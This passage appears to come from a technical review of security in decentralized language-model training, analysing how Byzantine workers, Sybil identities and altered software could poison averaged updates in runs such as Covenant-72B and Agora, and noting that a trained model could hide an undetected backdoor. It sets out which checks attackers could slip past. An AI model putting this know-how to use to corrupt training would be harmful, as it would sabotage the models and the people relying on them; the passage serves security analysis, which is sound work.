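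The averaging step, however, has no proven tolerance for Byzantine workers. Scaling prevents one worker from dominating through a huge update. If 16 of 17 selected workers send g and one sends −g, the average is still 0.88g. But the honest vectors are identical, so a rule with a finite κ would have to return exactly g. Scaled averaging therefore has no finite κ, and the guarantees based on κ don't apply to it.

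Attackers gain more influence when honest updates disagree. Suppose all updates have length 1, but the 14 honest ones point in such different directions that their average has length 0.2. Their sum then has length 2.8, and three attackers pushing the opposite way can outweigh it. The validator would probably detect such sabotage eventually, because these updates would raise the loss, but it might not do so in time. In the run with 1.2 billion parameters, it compared only five workers per round, while the average included 15 updates, so at least ten entered the average without a loss test in that round.

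In the Gauntlet paper, Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour may go undetected and that a single bad update may do damage before the validator lowers the worker's score. They chose scaling because many of the more sophisticated robust methods need a lot of extra computation or slow training. They report that scaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine workers in practice, but give no measurements.

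Existing theory on compression does not cover Covenant-72B either. Its workers send 1.6% of their entries. Without error feedback, the filter of Ghosh and colleagues needs about 8%, even when only 1% of workers are Byzantine. Their version with error feedback allows messages this short, but it does not account for local steps or selection by loss.

### Why free identities undermine the fraction

A limit on α, the share of registered workers that are Byzantine, is useful only if an attacker cannot register as often as it likes. If 24 honest workers are active and registration is easy, one attacker can register 25 times and hold a majority. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

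*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes how one party can pose as many participants at once or leave and rejoin as a new one. The paper concerns model theft rather than sabotage, but rejoining also helps a saboteur, who can abandon an identity with a bad record. Defences that rely on past messages then have to start again. The paper assumes an honest majority and an attacker with only a small share of the total computing power.

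Computing power is a better basis for a limit than the number of identities, because it costs money. Gauntlet discourages multiple registrations by making payments rise with the square of a worker's adjusted score. If scores were proportional to computing power, ten GPUs working as one participant would earn in proportion to 10² = 100, while ten participants with one GPU each would together earn in proportion to 10 × 1² = 10. This gives a profit-seeker a reason to register only once, but it does not stop an attacker who is willing to lose money.

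Each identity also has to produce useful updates for a while to get into the average. In Covenant-72B, a majority of 17 contributors is nine, which would take at least 72 B200 GPUs if every identity did the expected work. A company or government could afford that. An attacker might need fewer GPUs if it did most of the training once and then added a few steps on each identity's assigned data.

The number of honest participants is uncertain too. Lidin and colleagues can say only that at least 70 took part in Covenant-72B, because a blockchain identity can change owners. An operator who doesn't know how many separate parties are present cannot easily justify any value of α.

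### Agora's check at the door

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 40-day public run in May and June 2026 that trained Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion parameters. The run involved 330 contributor nodes from 176 operators, with about 60 active at a time. Most used consumer graphics cards. Agora tries to keep altered software out of the run.

A service called the Authorizer decides which machines may join. It checks their hardware and connection, requires an account, and verifies that they run an unmodified copy of the training software. An approved machine receives a signed credential, which other machines can verify without contacting the Authorizer. Credentials expire quickly, so the operator can remove a misbehaving machine by not renewing its credential.

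Once machines have joined, no central orchestrator directs the training. The model is divided into seven consecutive stages, and each worker holds only one. Small programs called trainers send each batch of text through one worker per stage and then back to compute gradients. Workers in the same stage update their own copies and average 5% of the parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps.

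Avraham and colleagues nevertheless state that the run "was not decentralized". Their company, Pluralis, operated the first and last stages and four workers in each of the five middle stages. Those four workers also computed all the averages for their stage, each for its own share of the parameters, so together they acted as the stage's master.

These machines computed an ordinary weighted average, so a worker with altered software could move the result to any value, as in the basic argument against averaging. It could probably also increase its own weight, because the weights depend on how many samples each worker has processed, and the workers keep that count themselves. Agora therefore relies on the Authorizer's check instead of an honest majority.

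It is unclear how much protection the check provides. In Google's system for Gboard, special hardware proves which program is running. Agora's Authorizer verifies the software package when a machine joins, but the owner has full control of the machine and could presumably change the program afterwards. The operator also monitors the loss and gradients for sudden changes and saves the model every 500 steps, so it could undo an obvious attack.

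Dividing the model into stages also creates a danger that the master–worker model leaves out. Workers pass intermediate results (activations) to other stages, and a false activation makes honest workers there compute wrong gradients. If 10% of the workers in each of five middle stages are Byzantine and all workers receive equal shares of the work, only 0.9⁵ = 59% of batches pass through only honest workers. Above about 13%, most batches pass through at least one Byzantine worker, so an honest majority of workers no longer ensures that most gradients are correct.

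*SENTINEL* (2026) tested such attacks on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, divided among 128 workers in 16 stages. A quarter of the workers in each stage were malicious. False activations were as threatening as false gradients. Its detection method, which compares workers' messages with running averages, reliably detected most of the attacks. When malicious workers sent random values as gradients, the method caught all of them, after one step on average. The final loss in that test was 3.8, compared with 9.6 without verification.

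### Attacks that neither run tested

Avraham and colleagues tested Agora against machines that fail. On a smaller model, they made workers hang or quit while averaging. Training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed a round, and recovered once the failing workers were gone. The public run continued through 607 departures. In all these cases, workers either sent correct values or stopped sending, which corresponds to a crash in the Byzantine model.

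The report on Covenant-72B contains no attack experiment. Earlier simulations of Gauntlet included two non-malicious workers, one that trained on twice as much data and one whose model was three rounds out of date. The validator's ratings distinguished both from an ordinary worker.

Neither team measured what happens when several workers collude, when false updates stay within the normal range, or when one party operates many identities. The good results of the two runs do not show whether training would withstand these attacks, because nobody knows how many attackers took part, if any. Either model could contain a backdoor that has no visible effect on its training loss or benchmark scores.
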